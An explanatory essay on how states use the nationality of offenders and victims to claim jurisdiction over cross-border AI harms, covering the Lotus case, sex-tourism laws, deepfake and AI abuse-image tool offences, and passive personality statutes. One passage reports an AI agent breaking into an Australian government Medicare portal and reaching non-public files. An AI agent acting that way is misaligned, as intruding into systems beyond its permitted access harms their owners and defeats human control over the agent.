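# Nationality-based jurisdiction over AI harms across borders

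## When a state may apply its law to conduct abroad

In international law, jurisdiction means a state's legal authority over people, property and events. It is mainly territorial, meaning that a state makes rules for what happens inside its borders and enforces them there. But states also apply some of their laws to conduct abroad, sometimes because of the nationality of the people involved. This nationality-based jurisdiction is called active personality when the person who acted is the state's national, and passive personality when the victim is. Both developed in criminal law. States have used active personality against citizens who travel abroad to abuse children, and passive personality against terrorists who kill their citizens overseas.

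Both grounds may have a new use in cases involving artificial intelligence (AI). A company can train an AI system in one country, a stranger can alter it in another, and the person it harms may be in a third. No general treaty settles which of these states may apply its law. The rules are customary, meaning they come from what states do and what they accept as binding.

### Making law, trying cases, compelling obedience

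Lawyers, above all in the United States, divide jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law for conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try cases about it, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience by arrest, seizure or search. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, uses this division in its Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a summary of the law published in 2018. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, explains that the powers are kept apart because different rules govern each.

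A parliament exercises jurisdiction to prescribe when it makes it a crime for citizens to sell a certain poison anywhere in the world. The law binds a citizen who sells the poison abroad, even while she stays away. The police can arrest her and a court can try her if she comes home, but her own state's police may not go abroad to arrest her.

This last limit is the firmest. In *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018) describe jurisdiction to enforce as strictly territorial. All three were reporters, or principal drafters, for the Restatement's chapters on jurisdiction. A state may act on foreign soil only if the other state consents, though it may ask that state to extradite a suspect. Nobody seriously argues that a state may send officers abroad to seize an internet company's servers, but Ryngaert's handbook chapter, *International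 jurisdiction law*, treats it as unsettled whether a state may order the company to hand over data that it stores on servers abroad.

The rules on jurisdiction to adjudicate are far looser than those on jurisdiction to prescribe. French courts, for example, will hear some civil claims because the plaintiff is French. Other states think this excessive, but Dodge and colleagues point out that they refuse to enforce the resulting judgments rather than protest that France is breaking international law. Ryngaert is less sure that international law leaves courts so free. The disagreement matters mostly for private lawsuits, where a court may apply another state's law. In criminal cases, courts apply their own state's law, so the argument is nearly always about jurisdiction to prescribe.

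### Five grounds for making law

A state usually bases its jurisdiction on territory. It may regulate what happens on its soil, including an offence that only partly happens there. If a man fires across a border and kills someone on the other side, both states have a territorial claim. Effects jurisdiction extends this to conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. The standard example is a price-fixing cartel. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) traces the modern practice to a 1945 ruling in which a US appeals court applied American competition law to foreign dealings that the parties had meant to affect US markets, and that did so. Trading partners objected strongly, but the European Union later adopted much the same approach.

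Active personality, or jurisdiction based on the nationality of the person acting, is the least controversial ground for regulating conduct abroad. For example, the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for an American to bribe a foreign official overseas. The act also covers American companies, though separate rules are needed to determine which companies count as American.

Passive personality, which bases jurisdiction on the victim's nationality, is less accepted than jurisdiction based on the offender's nationality. The United States makes it a crime to kill a US national abroad, and states widely accept passive personality for terrorism. Outside terrorism, Ryngaert calls it arguably the most contested ground of jurisdiction, because it is not clear that every injury to a citizen concerns the citizen's state.

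The protective principle lets a state punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or basic functions. Forging its currency is the standard example. Under the universality principle, a state may punish piracy, genocide or torture even if it has no link to the crime, because these crimes are so grave. An AI harm would fall under universality only if it amounted to one of these crimes.

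Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* counts effects separately and so lists six grounds. It also notes that no ground outranks another, which causes a good deal of trouble in practice. Several states may have jurisdiction over the same act, and customary law has no rule for choosing between them.

### From the Lotus to the "genuine connection"

The leading case arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when a French mail steamer, the Lotus, hit and sank a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, killing eight Turks. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, a French citizen. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute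 unless a rule forbade it.

The Permanent Court of International Justice found for Turkey in 1927, on the president's casting vote after the judges split evenly. The Court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. But on its own territory a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws to acts abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions. The Court found no such prohibition in this case. Demons's negligence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory, so France and Turkey both had jurisdiction.

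The sinking of the Boz-Kourt was an accident, as many AI harms are. The judges in Lotus considered an argument that an unintended death cannot be located where the victim dies, but they knew of no international rule that obliged Turkey to accept it. They declined to decide whether the victims' nationality would have been enough by itself to give Turkey jurisdiction, so Lotus is authority for effects jurisdiction but not for or against passive personality.

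States have not treated the permissive half of the Lotus judgment as law. Judge Loder objected in dissent that it allowed states to do anything that treaty or custom did not prohibit, and Criddle reads it as an invitation to legal imperialism. Dodge and colleagues conclude that state practice has moved away from Lotus, and that a state must now have a "genuine connection" with whatever it wants to regulate. A state usually shows this connection through a basis such as territory, effects or nationality.

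On the Lotus reading, a state that objects to a foreign law has to find a rule prohibiting it. The newer test shifts the burden to the state that made the law, which has to show a "genuine connection". Ryngaert regrets that the drafters left that term undefined, and asks whether a foreign deal acquires a real link to the United States merely because a bank clears the payment in dollars there. He has also found little evidence of states invoking the test to restrain one another. The test is a better statement of the law than Lotus, but for now it rules out few claims of jurisdiction.

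### A worked case

An example with six states shows how different grounds can apply to different states in one AI case. A company incorporated in state A trains a general-purpose model and publishes it. An engineer who is a citizen of B but lives in C modifies the model to give medical advice. The customer, a clinic in D, uses the modified system to answer patients' questions online. One patient, a citizen of E, is staying in F when the system recommends a dangerous dose. She follows the advice and is badly hurt. The company and the engineer are both developers, since one trained the model and the other substantially modified it. The clinic is the deployer.

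Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a US company's open model. Tran observes that the firm's liability at home may be fairly clear, while the original developer's liability remains unsettled.

| State | Link to the case | Ground it can claim | Whose conduct the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company that trained the model is A's national | Active personality; also territory if the training took place in A | The company's |
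| B | The engineer is B's citizen | Active personality | The engineer's |
| C | The engineer modified the model there | Territory | The engineer's |
| D | The clinic uses the system there | Territory; also active personality if the clinic is D's national | The clinic's |
| E | The patient is E's citizen | Passive personality | That of anyone responsible for the harm |
| F | The patient suffered the harm there | Territory and effects | That of anyone responsible for the harm |

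The protective principle and universality do not apply here, because a wrong dose does not threaten any state's security and is not a crime of universal concern. If the system had attacked a tax office in F, F could also have relied on the protective principle.

A seventh state, G, does not belong in the table either. Suppose G passed a law on medical chatbots worldwide and tried to apply it to the engineer. Under the Lotus reading, objectors would have to find a rule prohibiting this, but under the genuine-connection test G would have no claim to jurisdiction.

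E does better to rely openly on its citizen's nationality, and accept that this ground is contested, than to claim a substantial effect on its territory. The citizen may come home needing years of treatment, but almost any injury to a citizen has some cost at home. If such costs were enough, effects jurisdiction would make passive personality redundant.

A ground of jurisdiction only permits a state to legislate. If E has no statute that makes the engineer or the company liable for this kind of harm, its prosecutors have no law to apply, even if passive personality would permit one.

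### Why AI strains territorial rules

Everyone knew where the ships were in the Lotus case, but the place of an AI system's conduct can be hard to determine or easy to choose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which considers whose law an AI system should obey, lists where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. These places can all be in different countries.

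A developer can rent computers abroad to train a model and then sell remote access to it almost anywhere. A law that covers only training within a state's territory does not reach that developer, even if it sells to customers there. Rättzén describes this loophole in copyright, where a developer copies its training data in a country that allows the copying and then offers the model to customers in countries that do not.

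A trained model can also be copied, because it consists largely of its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and anyone who has the files can duplicate them. Once the company in A has published its weights, A can do little on its own territory about copies in C. The person using a copy may also be hard to find. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that open models may require no user account and that users can hide behind proxies and shell companies.

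AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision and can work on other people's computers. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. An agent may run on a server in one state, for a user in a second, and do its damage in a third, and each state can plausibly claim that part of the conduct took place on its territory. Australia's claim looks fairly easy to make because the intrusion affected an Australian government system, but a state in Australia's position may find that the people and the company it wants to question are on another continent.

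Territorial rules can yield too many claims to jurisdiction as well as too few. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, remarks that an online wrong may seem to have been committed everywhere if it counts as committed wherever people can see it. US authorities have claimed territorial jurisdiction over foreign bribery because emails passed through an American server. Ryngaert thinks such claims are problematic because the people concerned could not have foreseen whose law would apply. The problem would be greater for an AI service that sends its traffic through a dozen countries.

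### What nationality could add

Nationality could help fill the gap because it stays the same when the servers move. The engineer in the worked case remains a citizen of B whether she works in C or anywhere else. She can also be expected to know that B's law may bind her, but not that F's law may. Criddle adds a democratic argument, which fits engineers better than corporations. He objects to most extraterritorial lawmaking because it subjects people to rules that their own political community never accepted, but he exempts laws for a state's own expatriates, provided they keep their full political rights.

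When a US company operates a data centre abroad, the host state has territorial jurisdiction over the site, and the United States can claim active personality jurisdiction over the company. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment value, the study's rough proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US-operated share of value was 56%. These figures are uncertain because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. They also caution that a claim to jurisdiction is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

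Passive personality can still apply when nobody can trace the user of a copied model, because the victim is usually known. Active personality is useless in that case because it depends on the offender's nationality. But the engineer in C cannot know that a citizen of E will one day rely on her system in F, so the advantage of fair warning is lost. Scher-Zagier illustrates the danger with the United Nations cybercrime treaty, which allows for passive personality. If a journalist reported that a US company had left a database exposed, and the data included that of Russian citizens, Russia could ask Turkey to arrest the journalist when she passed through Istanbul on holiday.

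None of this shows that states need nationality-based jurisdiction for AI. In the worked case, C, D and F have territorial claims without it, and F's claim covers everyone responsible for the harm. Nationality adds claims for B and E and gives A a secure one. These additions matter little if F has a suitable law and can get hold of the engineer, but they matter more if F has no such law or takes no interest in an injured visitor.

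Nationality-based jurisdiction may be most useful before anyone has been hurt. Under the Restatement's wording, effects jurisdiction covers conduct that "has a substantial effect" on the state's territory. A developer who trains a dangerous model in a country with no rule against it may have had no effect anywhere yet. State F, relying on effects jurisdiction, would have to wait for the harm, while States A and B could forbid their own nationals to do the work at all.

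## Active personality: law that follows the offender

Active personality depends only on the offender's nationality, not on where the act took place or the victim's nationality. The offender must normally have been a national at the time of the act, since a law cannot fairly bind someone who had no tie to the state that made it. Many statutes also cover foreign residents. This is strictly jurisdiction based on residence, but legislatures often put both groups in the same provision.

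International law sets almost no limit on what a state may forbid its citizens to do abroad. *Transnational Surrogacy, Active Nationality Principle, and the Legitimacy of (Transnational) Criminal Law* (di Martino, 2025) quotes a hypothetical example from the Supreme Court of Canada, in which Parliament makes it a crime for Canadians to smoke in the streets of Paris. The law would be absurd, but it would fall within active personality, although Canada could do little to enforce it until the smoker returned home.

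A rule this generous needs a justification, and lawyers have offered several.

### Allegiance, impunity and fellow citizens

The traditional justification is allegiance, the idea that a citizen owes obedience to her state wherever she lives. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, moved to France in 1924. An American consul served him there with two subpoenas to testify in a criminal trial that grew out of the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. He refused to return, and a court in Washington fined him $30,000 for each refusal, to be paid out of property he still had in the United States.

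The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Blackmer was still a citizen and still owed allegiance, so the justices treated the dispute as a matter between him and his government that raised no question of international law. They added that American statutes normally apply only within U.S. territory, and that Congress decides whether to extend them to citizens abroad. The case was fairly easy because giving evidence is a duty to one's own government, France had no stake in whether Blackmer performed it, and he had left property in the United States that the court could seize.

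Few people now defend allegiance as a basis for active personality jurisdiction. Di Martino finds it perhaps the most objectionable of the usual explanations, because it recalls the unlimited loyalty that absolute rulers demanded of their subjects.

A more practical justification is that active personality prevents impunity. Many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. If such a state also could not prosecute crimes committed abroad, its citizen could kill someone in a neighbouring country, return home and never face trial. Several treaties therefore oblige a state to prosecute any suspect it does not extradite. Pinto (2023), in *Human Rights as Penal Drivers across the World*, notes that these treaties also allow states to claim jurisdiction over their own nationals.

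Alejandro Chehtman, a legal philosopher whose work di Martino discusses at length, has a good reply to the impunity argument. If refusing to extradite someone were enough to create a power to punish them, a state could punish anyone it refused to extradite, whatever their nationality. The argument also doesn't justify punishing conduct that was lawful where it happened, because nobody has escaped justice when the state where it happened never wanted a trial.

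The philosopher Antony Duff's account of criminal law looks more promising. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), he argues that people are always responsible to somebody in particular. A lecturer answers to her students and colleagues for her teaching, but not for her religion. In a liberal democracy, people answer for their crimes to their fellow citizens, through courts that act in the citizens' name. A citizen remains a citizen when she travels, so it seems to follow that she must answer at home for what she does abroad.

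Duff does not draw that conclusion. In later work that di Martino quotes, he argues that a rape in Poland is not a wrong within the civic life of England, and so is not a matter for English criminal law. He accepts that his theory makes sense of active personality, but says the theory "does not commit us to adopting" that principle.

### Citizens on paper and residents in practice

Di Martino defends active personality, but he argues that the punishment is legitimate because of the state's actual relationship to the whole situation the offender has brought about, not because of citizenship. His main example is an Italian law of November 2024 that punishes Italian citizens for surrogacy abroad, even in countries that allow it. The surrogacy takes place abroad, but the situation begins and ends in Italy, because the couples usually find a clinic through an agency that operates illegally there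 and return to ask the Italian authorities to recognise the child. Di Martino adds that the tie between state and offender is a matter of degree, and that it justifies punishing serious crimes committed abroad more readily than minor ones.

Suppose a man who has lived in England for twenty years on a foreign passport abuses a child while on holiday abroad. One of di Martino's better arguments is that people at home have a legitimate interest in knowing that such a man will be held to account if he returns to live near them. That interest does not depend on his nationality, so, as di Martino concedes, the argument supports jurisdiction over crimes abroad in general rather than over nationals in particular.

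A woman born in Australia who has never lived in Britain may hold a British passport through her father. If allegiance is the basis for jurisdiction, British law binds her completely. But she has no neighbours in Britain to reassure, and Criddle's democratic argument does not cover her, because British citizens who have never lived in the country cannot vote there. Di Martino proposes that prosecutors hold back when a citizen has no real tie to the country. That is sensible, though it leaves her relying on a prosecutor's good judgement.

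Di Martino's objection holds up in both cases. Citizenship is useful evidence of a tie to a state and easy for courts to check, but it is a poor substitute for the tie itself. Legislatures seem to have recognized this. Pinto describes a 2019 Irish statute that covers people ordinarily resident in Ireland as well as Irish citizens, and the sex-tourism laws below all reach some residents.

Chehtman would go further and confine ordinary crimes to the territory where they happen. He argues that people benefit from living under a criminal law that is in force, and that a robbery in another country does not weaken the law at home. Di Martino answers that this depends on the facts, since a robbery in Germany by a member of an Italian mafia group could set off reprisals in Italy. An AI tool made abroad could similarly do harm at home. But a state that suffers such harm can rely on effects jurisdiction,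 so the example does little to support active personality.

### How three sex-tourism laws work

In the 1990s several rich countries passed laws against citizens who travelled abroad to abuse children, often in poorer countries where the police were unlikely to catch them. These laws are the most developed use of active personality against private individuals. They differ mainly in whether they require dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime both where it happened and in the prosecuting state.

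Australia acted early, passing the Crimes (Child Sex Tourism) Amendment Act 1994, which created offences for conduct outside the country, including sexual intercourse with a child under 16. Prosecutors have to show that the accused was an Australian citizen or resident at the time, but not that the act was a crime where it happened. The Act also allowed witnesses abroad to give evidence by video link. Parliament moved the offences into the federal Criminal Code in 2010.

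Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out the American offence in section 2423(c). Prosecutors must prove that the accused is a US citizen or permanent resident, travelled abroad or was living there even temporarily, and engaged in "illicit sexual conduct". That term covers paying for sex with anyone under 18, producing child abuse images, and any sexual act with someone under 18 that federal law would punish if it took place on federal territory. The maximum sentence is 30 years. American law is the standard throughout, so there is no dual criminality requirement.

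An earlier version of this law, passed in 1994, applied only to people who travelled in order to abuse a child, so prosecutors had to prove that a defendant had formed that intention before he left. Congress added the present offence in 2003 without that requirement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, confirms in its model jury instructions that the government need not prove any such intention during the journey. In 2013 Congress extended the offence to Americans who live abroad, who might not have travelled recently.

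Section 72 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* lets courts in England and Wales try certain existing sexual offences committed abroad as if they had been committed there. English courts had no such power before October 1996, according to *Rape and Sexual Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its lawyers. The original section 72 required dual criminality for everyone. Parliament dropped the requirement for British nationals in July 2008 but kept it for residents.

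Under the current *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a British national who acts abroad is guilty if the act would be a listed offence in England and Wales. A foreigner who lives in the United Kingdom is guilty only if the act was also a crime in the country where it took place. The same condition applies to someone who was neither a British national nor a UK resident at the time but became one before the case began. Without it, that person could be punished for something that was legal where they lived and that British law had not forbidden them to do.

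The dual criminality condition is weaker than it looks because the court assumes that the act was a crime abroad unless the defendant serves a notice explaining why it was not. The prosecution has to prove the foreign law only if the defendant serves that notice. In the Crown Court, the judge, not the jury, decides whether the condition is met.

### The American constitutional cases

Defendants in the United States have challenged section 2423(c) under the Constitution rather than international law. Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the Constitution lists no power over citizens abroad. The government at first relied on the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, an odd basis for a law against child abuse.

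Michael Clark, the defendant in *United States v. Clark* (2006), had lived mainly in Cambodia for about five years and had paid two boys for sex. The Ninth Circuit held that travelling abroad and paying for sex had a sufficient connection with foreign commerce for Congress to criminalise the conduct. It did not decide whether Congress could also criminalise unpaid abuse abroad.

In *United States v. Bollinger* (2015), the Fourth Circuit considered unpaid abuse by an American clergyman who had molested girls in Haiti. The court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress may regulate conduct that "demonstrably" affects foreign commerce. The usual test for commerce between American states requires a substantial effect, so the court gave Congress broader power over foreign commerce than it has over interstate commerce.

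Later courts preferred to base the law on a treaty. In *United States v. Park* (2019), which concerned an American living in Vietnam, the appeals court in Washington held that Congress could pass the law to carry out the United Nations protocol on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography. In *United States v. Rife* (2022), which concerned an American teacher who had abused girls in Cambodia, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the treaty supported the law. But it rejected the argument that Congress could punish unpaid abuse under its power to regulate foreign commerce, because it did not regard such abuse as commerce with a foreign nation in any ordinary sense.

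The government therefore won all four cases, but some of the grounds would not carry over to AI. Congress could probably use its commerce power against an American who sells a dangerous model from abroad. An American who gives the model away would be harder to prosecute under the reasoning in *Rife*, unless the United States had joined a treaty on the subject. Australia has had less trouble. Its High Court upheld the child sex tourism law in *XYZ v Commonwealth* (2006) because the federal parliament's power over external affairs extends to conduct outside the country.

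### What the numbers show

Good figures are scarce. TRAC's *Transportation of minors*, a page of statistics from a research group that compiles federal court data, counts 104 prosecutions and 67 convictions under section 2423 in the 2026 fiscal year up to June. Those figures cover the whole section, including people who took children across state lines, so the number of sex tourists must be smaller and could be much smaller. The figures also don't give a conviction rate, because many people convicted in one year were charged in an earlier one.

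The British figures are worse because no government department or national police body kept national statistics on the use of section 72, as the public inquiry IICSA found in its *Children Outside the United Kingdom Phase 2 Investigation Report*. IICSA concluded that prosecutors used the section "relatively rarely", partly because of a principle that the country where the offence occurred should prosecute first. It also criticised the suggestion that section 72 was only a last resort, because the quality of justice in the other country may be poor.

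Between 2013 and 2017, 361 British nationals asked for consular help after being arrested abroad for child sex offences, and IICSA regarded them as only a fraction of the offenders. There were 78 requests in 2017, up from an average of about 71 a year over the previous four years. Britain had dropped the dual criminality requirement for its nationals years earlier, yet these figures show no sign of deterrence. They don't prove that the law failed to deter anyone, though, because arrests can also rise when police work harder.

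The same figures show that foreign police were arresting a fair number of British offenders. Section 72 seems to have been used mainly for cases that the other country could not or would not handle. It can be worth having for the victims in those cases, but a man deciding whether to travel has more reason to fear the local police.

### Why the model worked as well as it did

Child sex tourism suited active personality unusually well. Almost every state treats the sexual abuse of children as a grave crime, so a prosecuting state was rarely imposing its own values on others. The offender was a particular person who had been in a particular place, and a child could often identify him. Most tourists go home, where their own police can arrest them. Host states had little reason to object when a foreign government punished men who had abused local children. In Clark's case, the Cambodian police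 arrested him, and Cambodia then let the United States take over the prosecution.

Violations of the Italian surrogacy law are hard to investigate abroad because some countries do not consider surrogacy wrong. The offenders are easy to identify because they return and ask the authorities to register a child, but a country that licenses surrogacy has no reason to help Italy investigate clinics there. Although Italy may still convict people on the evidence it finds at home, it cannot expect the sort of help that Cambodia gave the United States.

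There is also less need for dual criminality, the requirement that an act be a crime where it was committed, when the offence is grave and countries agree that it is wrong. If nearly every country punishes an act, dropping the requirement affects few defendants beyond those who exploit a gap in a local law, such as a lower age of consent. If countries disagree, dropping it means punishing people for conduct that was legal where they acted. A state that applied the sex-tourism model to a disputed use of AI would be dropping dual criminality, the model's most aggressive feature, without the agreement that made this tolerable.

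### AI offences that can already follow nationals

Active personality jurisdiction now extends to some offences involving AI. The European Union's Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, covers sexual deepfakes. Article 5 requires member states to punish anyone who makes or alters an image so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activity, and then makes it accessible to the public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Threatening to publish such an image to coerce someone is also an offence, but making one and keeping it private is not.

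Article 12 requires each member state to take jurisdiction when the offender is its national, wherever he acted. Member states may also take jurisdiction when the offender habitually lives on their territory, or when the victim is their national or resident, provided they inform the European Commission. Italy should therefore have jurisdiction over an Italian who publishes a sexual deepfake from Thailand.

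A directive binds states, however, not individuals, so the Italian in Thailand commits an offence only under a national law. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to pass the laws they need. Many European criminal codes apply dual criminality to offences abroad, which means the act must also be a crime where it was committed. A national law that kept this requirement for deepfakes would not reach someone who worked from a country with no rule against them.

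The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, however it was produced, so the Act already covers realistic AI-generated images. Because the offence is on the list that section 72 uses, a British national who generates such images in another country can face trial in England, even if they are legal there.

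Parliament has since legislated on the tools themselves in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. Its own section 72 creates an offence in England and Wales of making, possessing or supplying AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the official legislation website still marked it "prospective". Section 99 adds an offence of making or supplying generators of fake intimate images, commonly called nudification tools.

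A tool offence suits active personality because the developer commits it by making or supplying the generator. Prosecutors need not find a later victim or connect the developer to what a user did. Under the EU's deepfake offence, by contrast, the main offender is the person who publishes the image, and the software's maker is liable only if a court treats him as an accomplice.

But an offence in a British statute does not automatically apply to Britons abroad. The older section 72 applies only to the offences on its list. A British developer who builds an image-generator or a nudification tool in another country commits the relevant new offence there only if Parliament has added that offence to the list or extended its reach in some other way. This is easy to overlook when the new offences sit among older ones that do apply abroad.

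The 2026 Act strengthens enforcement against people who return to Britain. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, border officers can require a traveller to unlock a phone or computer if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse material. The power applies to foreigners as well as Britons, because it depends on being at the British border.

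### The engineer from B

In the worked case, the engineer is the citizen of B whose medical system, built in C, injured a patient. B may apply its criminal law to her, but how much it could achieve depends on the offence.

Suppose first that she had built a generator of child abuse images instead. If B had a tool offence that covered its nationals abroad, the case would look much like sex tourism. Most states would consider her conduct gravely wrong, and C would probably help B or prosecute her itself. But investigators would need her files and accounts rather than a child's testimony, and they might struggle to identify her if she had published the tool under a false name.

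The medical system is a much weaker case. The engineer meant to help patients, and her fault was at most carelessness. States differ over how carefully a developer must test such a system and whether failing to do so should be a crime. If C has no such crime and B requires dual criminality, the prosecution fails. If B does not require it, B would be punishing her for work that was lawful in C, where she lives, and C might well refuse to help.

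The engineer may also never return to B, since she has a job and perhaps a family in C, whereas a sex tourist usually has a return ticket. B could still fine her if she owned property there, as the United States did with Blackmer. If she left B as a baby, B has little basis for punishing her beyond her citizenship.

B would do better to choose a narrow rule and announce it in advance. For example, it could forbid its nationals to release a medical system they know is dangerous, and leave ordinary carelessness to C, where the engineer did the work. The rule should state expressly that it applies abroad and define the offence by the developer's conduct, not the resulting harm. Even then, B could enforce it only against an engineer who returned, had property in B, or lived in a country willing to extradite her.

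## Passive personality: law that follows the victim

Passive personality depends only on the victim's nationality. If a Brazilian injures a French citizen in Brazil, France may claim jurisdiction even though the attack had no other link to France. The victim must normally have been a national at the time of the offence, so a later change of nationality makes no difference.

The people punished under passive personality are therefore usually foreigners, often for what they did in their own country. States were much slower to accept this kind of jurisdiction than active personality.

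### An editor in Paso del Norte

The classic dispute over passive personality began in 1886, when A. K. Cutting, an American editor in the Mexican border town of Paso del Norte, attacked the character of Emigdio Medina, a Mexican who was about to start a rival paper. The two men settled, but Cutting then called Medina a coward in the El Paso Herald, on the Texan side of the border (Scher-Zagier 2025, *Jurisdictional Creep*). When Cutting returned to Mexico, the police arrested him, and a court sentenced him to a year's hard labour for the Texan article.

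The prosecutors relied on a Mexican law covering crimes against Mexicans anywhere. Thomas Bayard, the US Secretary of State, protested that Mexico could then jail any American editor who had criticised a Mexican and later crossed the border. The State Department also complained that Americans would face "not merely a dual, but an indefinite responsibility", since they would have to answer to every state whose citizens they might offend.

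Cutting went free that August after Medina withdrew his complaint, but neither government conceded the legal point. The Mexican code already required dual criminality, but that safeguard did not satisfy the Americans. The trial judge also argued that copies of the Herald had circulated in Paso del Norte. That is a territorial claim, and today it would probably attract less protest than the passive personality claim that made the case famous.

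John Bassett Moore, who wrote the State Department's report on the affair, sat as a judge in the Lotus case forty years later. He agreed that Turkey could try the French officer for deaths on a Turkish ship, but dissented because the prosecution rested on a Turkish law much like the Mexican one. Under such laws, he argued, a traveller takes his own country's criminal law with him and imposes it on everyone he meets. Within an hour, someone living in a busy commercial city might "unconsciously fall under the operation of a number of foreign criminal codes". The developer of a popular chatbot could fall under as many within a second, because people of many nationalities use it at the same time.

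American lawyers held to this view for decades. A group at Harvard left passive personality out of an influential draft treaty in 1935 because it thought other grounds served every legitimate purpose. The American Law Institute still rejected the principle in 1965.

### The American reversal

Terrorism changed the American position. In 1984 Congress passed the Hostage Taking Act, which implemented a United Nations treaty and covers taking an American hostage anywhere. In October 1985 four Palestinian gunmen hijacked an Italian cruise ship, the Achille Lauro, off Egypt and murdered Leon Klinghoffer, a 69-year-old American who used a wheelchair. The hijackers surrendered in Egypt in return for safe passage. American fighter jets forced the airliner carrying them to land in Sicily, but Italy insisted on trying them itself. The United States could have charged them with taking hostages, but it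 had no general law against murdering an American abroad.

Congress passed a passive personality law in August 1986, a hundred years after Cutting's release. The law, now section 2332 of title 18 of the US Code, punishes anyone who kills an American or commits serious physical violence against one outside the United States. It covers involuntary manslaughter, with a maximum of three years in prison.

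But the government may not prosecute unless the Attorney General, or the most senior subordinate responsible for prosecutions, certifies in writing that, in that official's judgment, the offence was intended to coerce, intimidate or retaliate against a government or a civilian population. This leaves Spain to deal with a fatal bar fight in Madrid, or a death there caused by a badly tested medical chatbot, even though the chatbot death might well be involuntary manslaughter.

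The certificate also makes section 2332 look like a use of the protective principle, since a terrorist attacks a state through its citizens. Senator Arlen Specter described the law that way in 1986. The United States had dropped its objection to passive personality only for violent crimes and terrorism. Scher-Zagier observes that every American statute the 2018 Restatement gives as an example of passive personality, more than a dozen in all, concerns one or the other.

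*United States v. Yunis* is the leading American case. Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man, helped hijack a Jordanian airliner in Beirut in June 1985 with several Americans on board. The hijackers released the passengers and then blew up the plane. Two years later FBI agents lured Yunis onto a yacht in the Mediterranean with the promise of a drug deal. They arrested him in international waters, which avoided an arrest on another state's territory, and sent him to Washington.

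The hijacking predated the 1986 law, so prosecutors charged Yunis mainly with hostage taking and air piracy. The appeals court in Washington upheld his convictions in 1991, ruling that the way agents had captured him did not prevent a trial. It held that the Hostage Taking Act plainly covered him because Americans were among the hostages, and that courts must apply a clear statute even if it conflicts with international law. The judges saw no conflict, because both universality and passive personality supported the prosecution. *Yunis* is therefore weak authority for using passive personality alone, or for crimes less serious than hijacking.

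### Suing instead of prosecuting

Section 2333, which Congress added in 1992, allows Americans injured by international terrorism to sue for three times their losses. But it did not guarantee that a court would have power over a foreign defendant (jurisdiction to adjudicate). In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out a $655 million award against the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the Palestinian Authority because the attacks had too little connection with the United States.

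Congress responded in 2019 with a law aimed at those two bodies. It treats them as consenting to such lawsuits if they pay people imprisoned for attacks that killed or injured Americans, pay the families of dead attackers, or conduct certain activities in the United States. The family of Ari Fuld, an American stabbed to death in the West Bank in 2018, relied on the law to sue.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Fuld v. PLO* (2025). It held that the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government, does not require as close a connection with a defendant as the Fourteenth Amendment requires in state courts. But the justices stressed that the law was narrow and served American foreign policy, and they did not decide how far Congress could extend the courts' jurisdiction.

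Congress could create a similar claim for Americans whom a foreign AI system injures abroad. After *Fuld*, a foreign developer could not defeat the claim merely by showing that it lacked the connections a state court would require. The developer could still argue that carelessly made software is very different from terrorism, and that it had done nothing resembling consent to jurisdiction.

### The French and German filters

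France and Germany have general rules not confined to terrorism. France introduced its rule in 1975 and widened it in 1994. Article 113-7 of its Penal Code covers every serious crime against a French citizen abroad and every lesser offence punishable by prison. It does not require dual criminality. France's justice minister told parliament in 1989 that such broad jurisdiction was "manifest imperialism".

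France filters these cases mainly through procedure. A victim can usually force a criminal investigation even if the prosecutor is reluctant. But for lesser offences committed abroad, only the prosecutor can start the case, and only after a complaint from the victim or the victim's family, or an official report from the country where the offence took place. A separate rule bars a second trial if a foreign court has acquitted the accused, or has convicted him and he has served his sentence.

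Section 7 of the German Criminal Code covers offences against Germans abroad only if the act is also a crime where it took place (dual criminality) or if no state's criminal law applies there. Prosecutors may decline to pursue offences committed abroad.

These filters protect people in different ways. Someone who wants to stay within German law can check in advance whether her conduct is legal where she acts. Under the French rule, she has to rely on a prosecutor's good judgment. That may be reasonable, since Scher-Zagier finds no clear sign that France uses the rule often, but it gives her little legal protection.

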